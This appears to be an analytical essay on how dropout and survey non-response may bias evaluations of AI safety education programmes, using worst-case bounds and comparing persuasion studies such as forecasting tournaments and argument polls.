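Woodside warns that the survey of ML Safety Scholars is biased towards graduates, because people who left did not take it. Worst-case bounds show how large that bias could be.

Suppose *N* people started a course, *n* answered the survey, and *k* of those said they had become more concerned. The true share of starters who became more concerned would be *k*/*N* if none of the missing people had, and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N* if all of them had. The gap between these two figures is the share of people who are missing, so it doesn't depend on how much the respondents agree with one another.

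Of the 104 people who started ML Safety Scholars, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The share of starters who came to think AI safety more important could be anywhere from 42 percent (44 of 104), if none of the dropouts did, to 82 percent (85 of 104), if all of them did. The 70 percent found among graduates lies within this range, but so do figures that would make the programme look much less persuasive.

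The range is wider for AGI Safety Fundamentals because 85 of the 168 people admitted did not answer. Between 35 and 120 of the 168 (21 to 71 percent) could have become more concerned.

| Survey result | Among those who answered | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Scholars: think AI safety more important | 70% of 63 | 42% of 104 starters | 82% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals: more concerned about AI risk | 42% of 83 | 21% of 168 admitted | 71% |
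| TARA: more motivated to work in AI safety | 79% of 19 | 71% of 21 selected | 81% |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023: interested in a safety career | About 25% of 18 | 7% of 63 attenders | 79% |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024: interested in a safety career | About 25% of 8 | 3% of 60 attenders | 90% |

TARA's range is narrow because it lost only two people, but the range for the German summer course is so wide that its survey is almost no guide to the group as a whole.

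The upper limit for ML Safety Scholars slightly overstates the programme's effect. Four of the 41 dropouts neither submitted the first assignment nor got in touch, so the programme probably had little chance to persuade them. Counting them as unchanged lowers the upper limit to 78 percent. The 2021 organisers don't say how many people never attended a session, so the upper limit for that course can't be corrected in the same way.

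The bounds can also test whether more people moved towards concern than away from it. At ML Safety Scholars, more did even in the worst case. If all 41 dropouts had come to think AI safety less important, 42 people in total would have moved away from concern and 44 towards it. That is a margin of only two people, but it is unlikely that every dropout changed their mind in the same direction.

If all 85 missing people had become less concerned, the 2021 result would be reversed, with 89 people becoming less concerned and 35 more concerned. But just to cancel the shift among respondents, at least 31 of the 85 would have to have become less concerned, even if none had become more concerned. That is 36 percent of the missing people, compared with 5 percent of those who answered.

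Worst-case bounds are almost useless for averages on a long scale. If all 85 missing people had gone from being certain they would pursue a safety career to being certain they wouldn't, the average likelihood among everyone admitted would have fallen by 45 points. If they had all gone the other way, it would have risen by 56. A more helpful figure is the change that would cancel the reported rise, which is an average fall of about ten points among the missing people. That could happen if many of them tried the subject and disliked the work.

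### Milder assumptions

A more realistic approach is to assume that a smaller share of the missing people than of the respondents became more concerned, and to calculate how much smaller that share would have to be before a conclusion fails.

| How often the missing people shifted, compared with those who answered | ML Safety Scholars: think AI safety more important | AGI Safety Fundamentals: more concerned |
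|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 70% | 42% |
| Half as often | 56% | 32% |
| A quarter as often | 49% | 26% |
| Never | 42% | 21% |

If dropouts from ML Safety Scholars came to think AI safety more important half as often as graduates did, the survey overstates the programme's effect on everyone who started by 14 percentage points. Most starters would still have shifted this way. For a majority to have shifted, dropouts must have done so at least about 28 percent as often as graduates, which means at least nine of the 41. That is plausible but far from certain, since some of them left very early.

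Fewer than half of the people admitted to AGI Safety Fundamentals probably became more concerned because of the course. For a majority to have done so, 50 of the 85 people missing from the survey would have to have become more concerned. That is 59 percent, well above the 42 percent among respondents.

Leavers could easily have changed their views half as often as finishers without being any more sceptical, because someone who leaves after two weeks has heard less of the case and had less time to think about it. The milder assumptions therefore help to estimate how much the surveys overstate the change in views, but they can't show that disbelief caused anyone to leave.

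The people missing from the final survey may also have changed their views more often than those who completed it. Newcomers have more to learn from the first readings than people who have already read a book on the subject, and they may find the workload harder to manage. If many newcomers became worried in the first two weeks and then dropped out because they were too busy, the final survey would miss some of the people the course affected most.

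### People who stayed but did not answer

Many of the people who didn't answer the 2021 survey had not dropped out. About 120 people attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, but only 83 people filled in the form, so at least 37 regular attenders did not. At most 48 of the 85 non-respondents attended less often.

The 37 regular attenders who did not respond could change the result considerably by themselves. If all 83 respondents were regular attenders, the share of regular attenders who became more concerned could be anywhere from 29 to 60 percent. So the survey leaves a wide range even for an organiser who only wants to know about people who stuck with the course.

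If the 37 shifted as often as the respondents and the other 48 shifted half as often, about 36 percent of everyone admitted became more concerned. The figure is 32 percent if all 85 shifted half as often, and 30 percent if the 37 still shifted as often as the respondents but the 48 didn't shift at all. Counting everyone who didn't answer as a dropout can therefore make a survey look slightly more misleading than it is.

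Whether students answer a survey often depends on how the organiser asks. *Bridging the Skills Gap* (2025), a study of a university class on programming with generative AI, reports that 17 of the 28 students submitted the university's evaluation, while all 28 took a survey designed for the course. The 11 who skipped the university's evaluation were still in the class and willing to give their opinions.

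The organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals warned that their respondents might not represent all participants. Their results on the optional projects contain a hint of how the two groups could differ. Most of the low ratings for the projects came from people who hadn't completed one. These people did answer the survey, so their dissatisfaction is on record, but others who had lost interest may have ignored the form. (A low rating for a project somebody had no time to do says little about their opinion of AI risk.)

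Organisers can reduce non-response more easily than dropout because they have often seen the non-respondents only a few weeks earlier. If the 37 regular attenders had answered, the range for everyone admitted would have narrowed from 51 percentage points to 29, and a few reminders might have achieved much of that reduction.

### Remembering an earlier opinion

Worst-case bounds don't correct for errors in the answers people gave. The 2021 participants had to compare their current views with what they remembered thinking before the course, and memory can be unreliable.

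The organisers had a good reason to ask participants at the end of the course about their earlier career plans. Applicants may exaggerate their interest in AI safety on the application form to get a place. If someone privately puts their chance of a safety career at 50 percent, writes 70 percent on the form and honestly reports 60 percent at the end, their interest has risen by ten points, but a comparison with the form shows a fall of ten.

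Asking at the end removes the incentive to exaggerate, but few people can say exactly how worried they were four months ago. They have to work it out from how they feel now and how they think the course changed them. Respondents spent an average of 4.8 hours a week on the programme, or about 34 hours over seven weeks, and people who have put in that much work may want to believe that it changed them. Others may have changed their minds so gradually that they forget they ever disagreed. Respondents could therefore overstate or understate how much they changed, and a survey taken only at the end can't show which is more common.

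ML Safety Scholars asked graduates what the programme had made them think, which is a harder question to answer accurately. A student has to remember their earlier view and separate the programme's influence from that of friends, news and other reading.

Very brief exposure to the subject can produce high percentages on survey questions like these. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 percent of respondents said they were more concerned, including 21 percent who were much more concerned. By comparison, 70 percent of ML Safety Scholars thought AI safety was more important after ten weeks of study.

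The two groups answered different questions, and the scholars had less room to change their views because 90 percent of them already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Still, three minutes of reading is unlikely to change people more deeply than a summer of work. Some of Wilson's respondents were probably reporting a passing mood or giving the answer that seemed expected after the reading, and some course graduates may do the same in end-of-course surveys.

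### Who reads the answers

ML Safety Scholars avoided non-response among its graduates by tying the survey to their pay. Students could earn $4,500 over the programme, and they had to complete the survey to receive the final instalment. The survey was anonymous. Graduates confirmed on a separate form, under their own names, that they had completed it, so Woodside could check who had answered without seeing what each person wrote.

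This arrangement is sensible, but the students still knew that the people reading their answers had paid them and hoped to interest them in AI safety. Some would have felt grateful, and a few may have doubted that the survey was really anonymous. Either could make a student less willing to say that the programme had made them think the problem was less important.

Graduates seem to have been fairly frank. Five told the people who paid their stipend that it was their main reason for joining. Some also said the programme had reduced their desire to do safety research, which Woodside did not think was necessarily bad, since many had joined to find out whether the work suited them. Students were willing to give these answers, so politeness probably doesn't explain all 44 reports that AI safety had become more important to them.

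The incentive got every graduate to respond to the survey, but it did not bring in people who had dropped out. Paying dropouts a small amount to take the same anonymous survey would have cost little compared with the stipends.

### Asking before and after

Surveying the same people at the start and end of a course avoids relying on their memory, but no introductory AI safety course appears to have published such a survey of beliefs in 2025 or 2026. The organisers of the Alignment Jams, a series of AI safety research events, surveyed participants' attitudes before and after some events, but offered to share the results only privately.

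Two recent studies used the method outside the courses. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested the effect of a short reading on AI experts. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opened with a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience joined in.

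Attendees used their phones to answer an anonymous poll before and after the event. It asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges. About 180 people attended, 129 answered the first poll, and 113 answered the second. The researchers could match both answers for 89 people.

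Afterwards, 29 of those 89 chose a higher range, six a lower one and 54 the same. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. So about a third moved up after an hour of argument, far fewer than the 79 percent who reported more concern after Wilson's three minutes. The audiences and questions differed, and a small change could leave someone in the same range. Still, the contrast is a reason to be wary of surveys that simply ask people whether they have become more worried.

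If the 40 people who answered only the first poll are included, the share who moved up could be anywhere from 22 to 53 percent. Kestin and Soares warn that people who did not answer may have differed from those who did. One of the two had given the talk, and they add that the audience may have felt some pressure to report more concern after a talk on the subject, even in an anonymous poll.

Unlike the course surveys, this survey recorded what those 40 people thought at the start. Kestin and Soares exclude them from the main analysis, but comparing their first answers with those of the 89 would show whether doubters were less likely to answer the second poll. A course that also surveyed its students at the start could run the same test on those who dropped out.

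The results also support the idea that newcomers shift most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine moved up and none moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. The groups held similar views before the event, so the difference was not due to newcomers starting out less worried. If a course loses newcomers faster than well-read participants, its final survey could understate how many people it persuaded, at least for a while.

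In a 2011 experiment, Geoff Anders spent three sessions with each of two undergraduate classes, trying to convince them that AI would kill everyone. The students had not signed up to hear about AI. *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness*, a LessWrong discussion of the experiment, quotes Anders's finding that students afterwards expected AGI to have a larger and worse impact than they had before. Students can't easily leave an ordinary class over one topic, so this is some evidence that the arguments can persuade people who did not choose to study them.

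One reader objected that a teacher with a captive audience could probably make students more afraid of almost anything, and suggested comparison classes on alien invasion or the biblical End Times. Another called the presentation heavily biased. Anders replied that the purpose was to test a method of persuasion, not to present the evidence evenly.

A reader also found a mistake that shows how missing answers can create a false effect. When students had answered only the second survey, their blank first answers were counted as zeros in one table, so a student who gave a rating of 7 at the end would have appeared to rise by seven points. Anders corrected the table. The conclusions did not change, because they came from a comparison that included only students who had answered both surveys.

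Small courses can survey participants at both the start and the end. *We Are AI* (2025) describes a course on responsible AI for people without a technical background. In summer 2023, 12 of its 15 participants answered both surveys, and that autumn 18 of 26 did. The paper gives completion rates of 92 and 86 percent because it counts only people who answered the first survey. The rates among all participants were 80 and 69 percent. Participants rated their own understanding, and the average rose from about 4 out of 10 to about 6. They were not asked how dangerous they thought AI was, though that question would have taken only a few more seconds.

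Harvard's first AI safety course, a for-credit research seminar in autumn 2025, ended with two surveys, with no reported comparison to students' earlier beliefs. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports that 21 of 69 students answered the staff's own form. For the official evaluation (Harvard, 2025), 44 of 65 students responded, though only 35 rated the course overall.

The written comments show why a survey has to ask which way people's views moved. One student wasn't very frightened of AI and had not changed research interests, but strongly recommended the course. Another had learned to treat AI's rapid growth with cautious optimism instead of fear. In summarizing their own form, the staff reported "more nuanced views on timelines and risks", which could describe someone who became either calmer or alarmed.

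Introductory courses already have most of what they need to track the beliefs of people who drop out. TARA got answers to about 90 percent of its weekly surveys, and AIS Collab Germany offered a short form after each session. If organisers asked about the risk of catastrophe at the first meeting and again every week, they would have a last recorded opinion for almost everyone who attended before dropping out. They might still miss the week in which a person gave up on the course, because someone who has just decided it is a waste of time is unlikely to fill in the form.

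## Career follow-ups that count everyone admitted

Organisers can often find out where someone works without that person's help, so careers are easier to follow than opinions after people leave a course. This lets organisers count everyone admitted instead of only those who finished.

Whether a follow-up counts only graduates or everyone admitted matters if people who are less interested in the field drop out more often. Suppose a course admits 100 people and 50 graduate, and that 20 of the graduates and two of the dropouts later work on AI safety. The rate is 40 percent among graduates but 22 percent among everyone admitted. If ten more people with no interest in such work had quit halfway, the rate among graduates would have been 50 percent, although nobody's career had changed. The rate among everyone admitted would still be 22 percent. Researchers who run drug trials include patients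 who stop taking the drug in their results for much the same reason.

### The 2022 alignment course

Only one introductory AI safety course appears to have a published career follow-up that starts from everyone admitted. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers a course that received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. The organisers estimated from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they checked participants' LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts, and sent out a survey. They concluded that 123 people were working on AI safety more or less full-time, an increase of 105.

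Of those 105 people, 85 had written on their applications that they wanted to work in the field and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, because they either intended to do something else or had not planned that far.

| Group | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety when admitted | 18 | 5% |
| Joined later, as they had hoped to | 85 | 25% |
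| Joined later, with no earlier interest in such a career | 20 | 6% |
| Not found to be working on AI safety | 219 | 64% |

(BlueDot gives the share working on AI safety in 2024 as 37 percent, but 123 out of 342 is 36 percent.)

The 105 people who joined the field make up 31 percent of those admitted, and 85 of them were already heading there. BlueDot claims the course helped these 85 find useful jobs sooner and do them better. That may be valuable, but they mostly believed in the cause already. The other 20, or 6 percent of those admitted, had no earlier interest and are closer to what most readers would call converts. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £1,400 for each person who joined the field and £7,500 for each of the 20.

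BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course, though in its conclusion it credits the course with all 20. "Most" could mean as few as 11 people, or 3 percent of those admitted.

BlueDot does not report how many entrants had initially expressed no interest, so we cannot tell how much people's plans on arrival affected whether they ended up in the field. If 62 of the 324 entrants not yet in the field had expressed no interest, they joined at the same rate as those who had, about 32 percent. If half of the 324 had expressed none, 12 percent of them joined, compared with 52 percent of the others.

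Even that comparison would not fully separate doubters from believers, because an accountant can be terrified of AI and still plan to remain an accountant. A course may also convince a nurse who then carries on nursing. The follow-up does not count people who changed their minds but kept their jobs, so the course could have persuaded many more than 20 people.

### How much the course caused

BlueDot had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 105 would have entered the field without the course. The course added at most 20 people if all 85 of those with plans would have entered anyway, and all 105 if none would have. If three-quarters of the 85 would have, it added about 41 people, or 12 percent of those admitted. The course may also have put off a few people who would otherwise have joined the field, and they would be among the 219.

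This was an unusually good period for finding such work. Companies and governments took much more interest in AI after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and BlueDot notes that graduates now have far more opportunities in AI safety than in 2022. Some people with only a vague interest at the start of 2022 would probably have joined the field by 2024 even if they had never heard of the course. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run it, later wrote that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so an organiser can never know which steps they took because of the course.

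The 108 unsuccessful applicants would have made a rough comparison group. They had filled in the same form, and the organisers could have looked them up online in the same way. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have overstated the course's effect, but it would have given some idea of how quickly interested people were entering the field at the time.

### What happened to the people who dropped out

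BlueDot counted dropouts among the 342 but could not identify them. It did not know who attended each session in 2022 because facilitators mostly ignored the attendance form. If 60 percent of the 342 finished, the 123 who went into the field could all be finishers, meaning that 60 percent of finishers and no dropouts did so. Alternatively, both groups could have entered the field at the same 36 percent rate. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities, but only the first would suggest that dropout had filtered out people with little commitment.

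Some of the 123 may have left the course early because they found a job in AI safety. A rate based on finishers would exclude them, so counting only finishers can occasionally understate success.

The method might also miss someone who works on AI safety in a government department and has no public profile, unless they answered the survey. BlueDot does not say how many people did, and those who dropped out after two weeks were probably less likely to reply to a survey of alumni. The total would also leave out people who joined the field in 2022 and left before 2024. These errors would make the total too low. But BlueDot's staff, who had an interest in a high total, decided which online traces counted as work motivated by AI safety.

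A job title is also only a rough guide to belief. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 follow-up of the MATS research fellowship, lists three former fellows who described their work as AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, at the AI company Anthropic, and one of them also did alignment work. The third helped start-ups that aim to make AI safer. These job descriptions don't show whether the fellows had stopped worrying about AI risk. Someone may build powerful models because they want a careful company to stay ahead, or take a safety job because they find the mathematics interesting.

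### One in four graduates

BlueDot Impact's homepage advertises a 25 percent success rate within six months but does not define "graduates" or "impactful roles". Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, looked for a definition of the roles, a denominator and a method, and found none.

An impactful role might be a research post at an AI company, a job in biosecurity or several months of self-directed study. BlueDot also gives people between $20,000 and $200,000 to leave their jobs and move into the field. If those grants count as roles, BlueDot can raise the percentage by awarding more of them.

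The meaning of "graduate" is just as uncertain. The 2022 follow-up calls the 123 graduates, although BlueDot had based its count on offers and could not tell who finished. In a page on its plans for 2024, BlueDot Impact wrote that more than 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, but acknowledged that it was not tracking attendance at the start of 2023. It now reports only 1,300 people for 2022 and 2023 together. BlueDot seems to have used "graduate" loosely in those years, perhaps for anyone who took part.

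If it still does, dropout has not inflated the 25 percent. But BlueDot now records attendance and awards certificates, so it may mean something stricter. The completion figures from its June 2024 alignment course give an idea of how much this could matter:

| If "graduate" means | Share of participants who graduate | Share of all participants with a role, if leavers never get one | If leavers get one half as often |
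|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who took part | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Attended the last learning session | 67% | 17% | 21% |
| Submitted a project | 50% | 13% | 19% |

If BlueDot used the strictest definition of a graduate and no leavers found impactful roles, 1,000 participants would produce 500 graduates, 125 of them in impactful roles. The advertised rate would then be 25%, twice the 12.5% rate for all participants. If leavers found such roles as often as graduates did, the two rates would be the same under any definition.

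BlueDot's 25 percent figure has also stayed the same while its number of alumni has grown. A copy of its homepage from March 2026, saved by Longterm Wiki, shows the figure beside a claim of more than 6,000 alumni. The homepage now claims more than 10,000. Newer graduates may have done as well as earlier ones, or BlueDot may not have recalculated the figure.

The 36 percent figure from 2024 and the current 25 percent are not comparable, so the difference does not show that the courses have become less effective. The earlier figure covers about two years and includes 18 people who were in the field from the start, while the newer one covers only six months after the course. BlueDot has also become more selective. It offered places to 76 percent of applicants in 2022 but now rejects more than half, and it looks for people who already plan to act, who would find jobs more often even if the course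 taught them nothing.

### Looking people up instead of asking them

Holton and Yagudin used both a survey and an independent search to assess AI Safety Camp, in which small teams spend a few weeks on a research project. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors had attended the camp. The survey received 24 responses, from about a tenth of all past participants. Four respondents, or 17 percent, considered the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the share among all 249 participants would be 1.6 percent.

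Holton and Yagudin then researched the careers of 101 people from three of the camps, whether or not they had answered. They found 21 who first published on AI after the camp, not counting papers from the camp project. Eight of the 21, or 7.9 percent of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field and so had plausibly changed direction.

That is about half the rate in the survey. If 7.9 percent also held for all 249 participants, people whose careers the camp changed were more than twice as likely as the others to answer the survey. With only four such answers, this could easily be chance, but organisers should expect this pattern when grateful alumni are the most likely to reply.

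The 7.9 percent is close to BlueDot's 6 percent, but BlueDot looked for people who had not planned a career in the field, while Holton and Yagudin looked for people who had not done similar research. Both figures could include people who would have joined anyway. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whom the camp had diverted into AI safety and was surprised by how many clear cases there were.

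### Follow-ups since 2025

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Most of the programmes are fellowships for people past the beginner stage. LASR Labs, for example, trains researchers, and its recruitment posts report that 90 percent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security.

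MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. Thomas-Walters points to an earlier MATS finding that 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without MATS, so the program's results may partly reflect whom it selects.

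Someone from MATS commented on the audit that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated the fellowship's impact in detail several times but never published the results. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training, responded to the audit with an assessment that reports its response rate and tries to estimate results for people who did not answer. It plans to add a comparison group for its next intake.

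Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with those who narrowly missed out, by checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. The two groups should be similar at the start because selectors can't reliably judge small differences between applicants. The comparison includes everyone who got in, even those who drop out, and doesn't require anyone to answer a survey.

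One objection is that a few outstanding participants may account for most of a programme's value, and they are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that those people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Borderline applicants may be more interesting for studying conversion anyway, since a selector who looks for firm plans will tend to place people like BlueDot's 20 near the cutoff.

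BlueDot is large enough to use this design alone, though many fellowships would need to pool their data. It could compare the neutral-rated applicants it accepted with those it turned down. It could also use its newer attendance records to identify people who stopped coming after a week or two, then look up what they did next. If they went into AI safety much less often than finishers who had arrived with similar plans, that would be a reason to suspect that the course was losing people who found the case weak, though a busy job could also have kept them from finishing the course and entering the field.

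## Surveys and experiments outside the courses

Course organisers have not tested whether hearing the rest of the case would have changed the minds of people who left unconvinced. Researchers elsewhere have surveyed sceptics, given them arguments to read and, in two projects, had them discuss AI risk for weeks or months.

### What sceptical experts know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey that Severin Field emailed to 1,090 people who work on AI, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 responded. Instrumental convergence is the argument, familiar from the introductory courses, that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and gather resources whatever their final goals. Only 21 percent of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. About as many, 23 percent,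 had the same familiarity with scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than people.

Respondents who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of those unfamiliar with it. Other links were weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which explains only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief.

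Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. This would be a persuasion effect, in which experts become worried by studying the arguments. But the same figures could arise without anyone changing their mind. They imply that about 10 percent of the people who trusted the off switch knew scalable oversight well, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. If people who already doubted the off switch were three times as likely to read about the subject, the survey would have produced the same figures. A belief filter in a course would produce the same pattern, since finishers would both know more and worry more than leavers.

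Some of the correlation may also come from the safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms because of their work. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. About 90 percent of the people Field emailed did not reply, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) reports that students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction deserves serious attention. Here too, the class may have worried them, or worried students may have chosen the class. In Kestin and Soares's audience at Harvard, newcomers arrived about as worried as well-read people. This is weak evidence against the idea that reading creates concern, although people new to the subject who weren't worried probably didn't attend.

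Field's respondents were hard to sort into believers and doubters. Although 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43 percent thought those risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Their written objections also varied. One respondent thought current methods would never lead to general AI, another was more worried about unethical companies, and a third expected harm to build up slowly through inequality and fake news. Trammell's argument predicts this variety, but a few selected comments can't show how common each objection is.

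### A tournament that changed few minds

A better test would give sceptics time to hear the arguments and reply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together experts on threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Williams, who co-wrote a summary with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast dozens of events and explained their reasoning, and the organisers offered money for persuading others.

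In a forecasting tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. This is easier with distant events, because nobody will soon prove a forecaster wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

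A reader's comment under the announcement puts the tournament's dropout rates at 19 percent for superforecasters and 51 percent for experts. The experts were the more worried group, and they were about 0.6 times as likely as the superforecasters to finish. If Williams's figures count everyone who started, the experts' share of participants fell from 47 percent to 35 percent. This change in composition would have lowered average concern, whereas people fear that dropout from the courses raises it.

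Among the experts, dropout may have had the opposite effect. The same reader suspected that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and therefore more worried about AI than the experts who left. The organisers could check this from the early forecasts of those who left.

Participants' comments suggest more ordinary reasons for losing interest. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on an early forecast, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. The same person felt little connection to a team of mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated disagreements and had wanted to set up calls. So although the tournament lasted for months, many of its sceptics may have rarely talked directly with people who were worried.

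### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tried a more intensive format in April and May 2023, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants read, made forecasts, and held discussions in writing and on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

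The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone spent at least 25 hours, the full length of BlueDot Impact's introductory course. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
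| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group moved further in percentage points, towards less concern. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

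The sceptics knew the case for worrying and still rejected it, which is a problem for Field's explanation. They expected very capable AI by 2100 as confidently as the other group did, so they were not simply doubtful about technology. The two groups disagreed about how soon such systems would surpass people at everything, how often the systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

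Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of this to deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the concerned participants thought about what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics were also warier of theoretical arguments with several steps. If many newcomers share that wariness, a course built on a long chain of reasoning could put them off even if each reading seemed sensible enough. One reader replied that arguing for a break with the past takes more steps than pointing out that it has never happened, because anyone who predicts it has to explain why it will.

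Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. A doubter in a discussion group may also pay attention to what the other doubters decide, but it is hard to tell what they concluded if they have left.

The organisers chose the sceptics for their scepticism, so their answers can't show how an ordinary sceptic would respond. The sceptics' starting estimate of 0.10 percent was about a quarter of the 0.38 percent that superforecasters in the earlier tournament gave for extinction from AI, though the two questions were not identical. People confident enough to join such a project as sceptics may be among the hardest to persuade.

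Defenders of the result reply that the tournament's superforecasters had not been picked in this way and hardly changed their estimates either. They add that people who start at 0.10 percent have room to rise, so if long discussion had exposed gaps in the sceptics' thinking, their estimates could have gone up by a percentage point or two and still been low.

The reply is partly convincing. Conversation was better in the collaboration than in the tournament, where it was poor, but the collaboration's sceptics were highly selected, more so than the tournament's. No one has yet had ordinary superforecasters spend 80 hours with the other side.

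People on opposite sides of a research dispute also commonly keep much of their original view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers in various fields whether working with an opponent had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34 percent described some change, 24 percent none, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. People's reluctance to change their minds about AI risk is therefore weak evidence that the arguments for that risk are unusually bad.

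The collaboration makes the pessimistic end of the worst-case bounds for the courses more believable. If the people who left resembled these sceptics, hardly any of them would have changed their minds had they stayed. But most course participants have not spent years building a reputation for careful forecasting, and the Harvard event suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade.

### How the forecasts have fared

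By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across three standard language-model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent.

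The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both had been too optimistic about green technology, for example. People's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so these results can't show which group is right about the long term.

The AI results make it harder to argue that the sceptics didn't change their minds because they understood the technology better. They may have been right to doubt that powerful AI would kill people but wrong about how quickly it would improve. Similarly, someone who left a course in 2021 because rapid progress sounded far-fetched may have become worried since then without returning to the course.

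### Short readings and single arguments

People have little time to drop out of an experiment that takes a few minutes, although some still do. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that focused on other technologies, and a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

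Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was not statistically significant, and the different readings had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that respondents' worldviews were already settled. The small sample could equally explain it. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading to the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. The 22 percent who stopped early may also have included some of the people who liked their reading least.

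Members of the public also changed their views little in polls by Nathan Young and a colleague at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a severe loss of power, read one of eleven arguments, and then answered again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

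A third of the respondents changed their answer within minutes, with nearly equal numbers moving in each direction. Some of this was probably noise, since more people moved when they answered with a slider, which is hard to set to the same number twice. An organiser who surveys participants before and after a course should expect some to move for no real reason, so the share who became more worried means little without the share who became less worried.

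One of the eleven arguments was a control that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. They may have judged whether the argument was sound and ignored whether it was relevant to human extinction. Course participants who rate a reading highly may likewise have enjoyed it without accepting its conclusion.

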